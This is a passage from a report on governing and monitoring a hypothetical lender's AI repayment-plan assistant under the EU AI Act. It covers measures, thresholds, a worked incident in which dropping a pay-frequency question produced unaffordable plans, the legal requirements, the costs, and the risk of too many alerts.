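| Customers can reach a person | Requests that wait over one working day | 5% | Phone and chat records | Head of customer service | Contact fewer customers until the queue clears | 18 months |
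| Ill or bereaved customers reach trained staff | Missed referrals in 50 staged conversations a month | 4 | Test results | Head of compliance | Send every mention of illness or death to staff | 10 years |
| The lender can trace every plan | Plans in the ledger without a complete log entry | 10 a month | Ledger and log | Head of technology | Suspend new plans until logging works | 18 months |
| Staff can stop the assistant | Minutes from alert to last automated offer in a quarterly drill | 20 | Drill record | Operations director | Fix the fault and repeat the drill within two weeks | 10 years |

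The lender keeps conversations for 18 months because repayment plans last up to a year and it allows six more months for complaints. It keeps monthly totals, which contain no personal data, with the technical documentation for ten years.

If the true rate of unaffordable plans stays at the staff baseline of 3%, the first measure will raise a false alarm in about 4% of months. It will raise the alarm in about 80% of months if the rate doubles, but in less than 25% if the rate rises only to 4%. This is why the assurance case includes slight declines in performance in its list of doubts.

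The staged conversations also let the lender test referrals without using anyone's medical history, because the customers are invented. It would need real data to find out whether ill customers end up with worse plans. Under the Act's new Article 4a, a provider of a high-risk system may use health data and other specially protected data to detect and correct bias, but only if strictly necessary and if other data will not do. The provider must record its reasons, restrict access and delete the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.

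### From contract to launch

In September 2027 the lender adds the assistant to its inventory, rates it as highly material and writes the claims. The lender needs the claims before it negotiates the contract because they determine which rights to ask for. The contract it signs on 30 September gives it advance notice of model changes, the right to stay on an old version during tests, and its own copy of every input and output.

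In October and November, reviewers check the 400 staff plans. This takes about 133 hours at 20 minutes per plan, and the lender cannot repeat it once most of the staff have moved to other jobs. The reviewers find 12 unaffordable plans, a rate of 3% (95% interval 1.7% to 5.2%). The ledger provides a second baseline: 14% of plans have two missed payments.

The risk team, which did not build the assistant, first looks for faults in the plan. It notices that the plan doesn't count customers who give up, so the lender adds that measure. The lender then sets its thresholds on 1 December, before the assistant has produced any results. After shadow running, the assistant starts with 5% of customers on 10 January 2028 and handles all 10,000 by April.

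### The breach in month six

In April, 19% of customers give up, just under the threshold. To stay under it, the arrears team shortens the conversation on 24 May and drops a question about how often customers receive their wages. The team treats this as a change of wording and runs no tests.

Most customers mention their pay dates anyway. Some just write "I get 450", and the assistant treats this as a weekly amount in euros. For someone who receives €450 a fortnight, it calculates a monthly income of €1,950 instead of €975.

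On 22 June the reviewers find their fifteenth unaffordable plan of the month, after reading 220 of the 300. Among the 55 customers with weekly or fortnightly wages, 11 plans are unaffordable, or 20%. Among the other 165, only four are. The supervisor would later read this record:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Measure and threshold | Unaffordable plans in the monthly sample; 15 of 300, set on 1 December 2027 |
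| Result | 15 of 220 by 22 June 2028; 11 of the 15 customers had weekly or fortnightly wages |
| Immediate action | The head of arrears ordered staff to approve every plan from 09:00 on 23 June |
| Cause | Since 24 May the assistant had not asked about pay frequency, and it treated some fortnightly wages as weekly |
| Customers affected | About 6,000 accepted plans in the period. Loan applications identified 1,500 customers with weekly or fortnightly wages, and staff found 312 unaffordable plans among them |
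| Remedy | All 312 customers had new plans and refunds of late charges by 14 July. The lender wrote to the other 4,500 |
| Serious incident report | The head of compliance decided against one on 28 June, after finding no serious harm to health or property and no sign of unlawful discrimination |
| Still unknown | How many of the 4,500 have changed jobs since they applied for their loans |
| Return to normal | The team restored the question on 26 June. The head of risk approved the return on 30 June, after 200 test conversations |
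| Change to the plan | Any change to the assistant's questions now requires those tests, and the log records the pay frequency behind each calculation |

This is good evidence of control, even though it describes a failure. The lender set the threshold six months before the result, a named manager acted the next morning, and someone outside the arrears team approved the return to normal. The payment ledger measure needs 90 days of payments, so it could not have given a full picture of even the earliest affected plans before late August.

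A supervisor would still ask why the faulty version ran for 30 days and why the lender had no rule requiring tests before someone removed a question. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company includes changes to a system's standing instructions among the events that should prompt reassessment, and prefers a targeted review if the firm can show that the rest of the system is unaffected. Running 200 test conversations in May would probably have found the fault and saved staff the roughly 500 hours they spent rechecking 1,500 plans.

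The record should also address whether the May change was a substantial modification under the EU AI Act, since the lender had not planned it in advance and it made the assistant less accurate. The European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines* lists guidelines on this question among those the Commission has planned.

### What the law requires and what is prudent

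The lender first has to decide whether the assistant is high-risk. Annex III covers systems that evaluate creditworthiness. The assistant does not decide whether to lend, but it works out what someone can repay, which comes close to evaluating creditworthiness, so the lender treats it as high-risk. A lender that disagreed would be wise to record its reasons.

| The EU AI Act requires | The Act leaves to the lender |
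|---|---|
| A monitoring plan before launch | The measures, the sample sizes and how often to check |
| Tests before launch against metrics and thresholds defined in advance | Thresholds for use after launch, and a baseline from the old process |
| Automatic logs, kept for at least six months | Longer retention, and checks of the log against the ledger |
| Competent overseers who can intervene and stop the system | Staged conversations and timed drills |
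| A framework of responsibilities for managers and staff | A named owner and deputy for each measure |
| Correction of faults and reports of serious incidents | Records of lesser failures, like the one in June |
| Technical documentation, kept for ten years | An assurance case or an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate |

If the lender had launched in November 2027, the Act's concession for systems already in use would have exempted it from nearly everything in the left-hand column as long as the design stayed the same. It would still have had to follow data protection and consumer credit law, and a bad monitoring plan could have harmed its customers just as much.

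Under the Consumer Duty, a British lender would have a stronger legal reason to measure whether customers can afford their loans and reach staff than to keep a particular kind of log.

### Cost, and what a small firm can leave out

The hypothetical lender's monitoring takes about 140 hours a month, roughly one full-time job, and 100 of those hours go to reviewing 300 plans. The assistant has taken over the work of about 27 people, so monitoring uses around 4% of the time the assistant saves, which does not seem excessive.

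The same monitoring plan would be excessive for a lender with 200 customers in arrears a month, because staff could handle those conversations themselves in 100 hours, less time than the monitoring would take. Instead, an employee can approve each of the 120 or so accepted repayment plans before it takes effect and record every correction. At five minutes each, this takes ten hours a month, and it both controls the system and measures its errors.

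A small firm can reasonably leave out certification, a separate AI committee and monthly staged conversations, and keep its assurance case to one page. It should still do four things, none of which takes specialist staff: check perhaps 50 old plans before launch, keep the assistant's inputs and outputs, name one person who answers for the system, and make sure that person can switch it off.

The Digital Omnibus extended a simplified way of meeting the quality management duty from microenterprises to all small and medium-sized enterprises, and it simplified their documentation. It did not exempt them from Article 72, though a small provider can argue that a short monitoring plan is proportionate.

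### Measurements nobody acts on

Large firms more often track too much than too little. Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company's example evidence package has eleven groups of items, from model versions to exit arrangements. The company recommends tailoring the package, but a cautious compliance department could easily put every item on a dashboard.

With seven independent measures that each raise a false alarm in 4% of months, the lender would have at least one false alarm in about a quarter of months. With 40 such measures, that would rise to about 80% of months. Staff would then be more likely to dismiss the real alarm in June, and the unread reports would count against the manager who received them.

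The lender can stop reporting a measure but keep recording the data, which it may want next year. This avoids most of the conflict between reporting fewer measures and gathering evidence early. The lender needs the facts behind a decision in case a customer disputes it, but it doesn't need a monthly chart and an owner for each one. A measure should have a threshold only if its owner can say what they would do on the day it was crossed, and has the staff to do it. Pay frequency did not need its own threshold, but if the log had recorded which frequency the assistant assumed, the lender could have found the affected customers in an afternoon without writing to 4,500 others.
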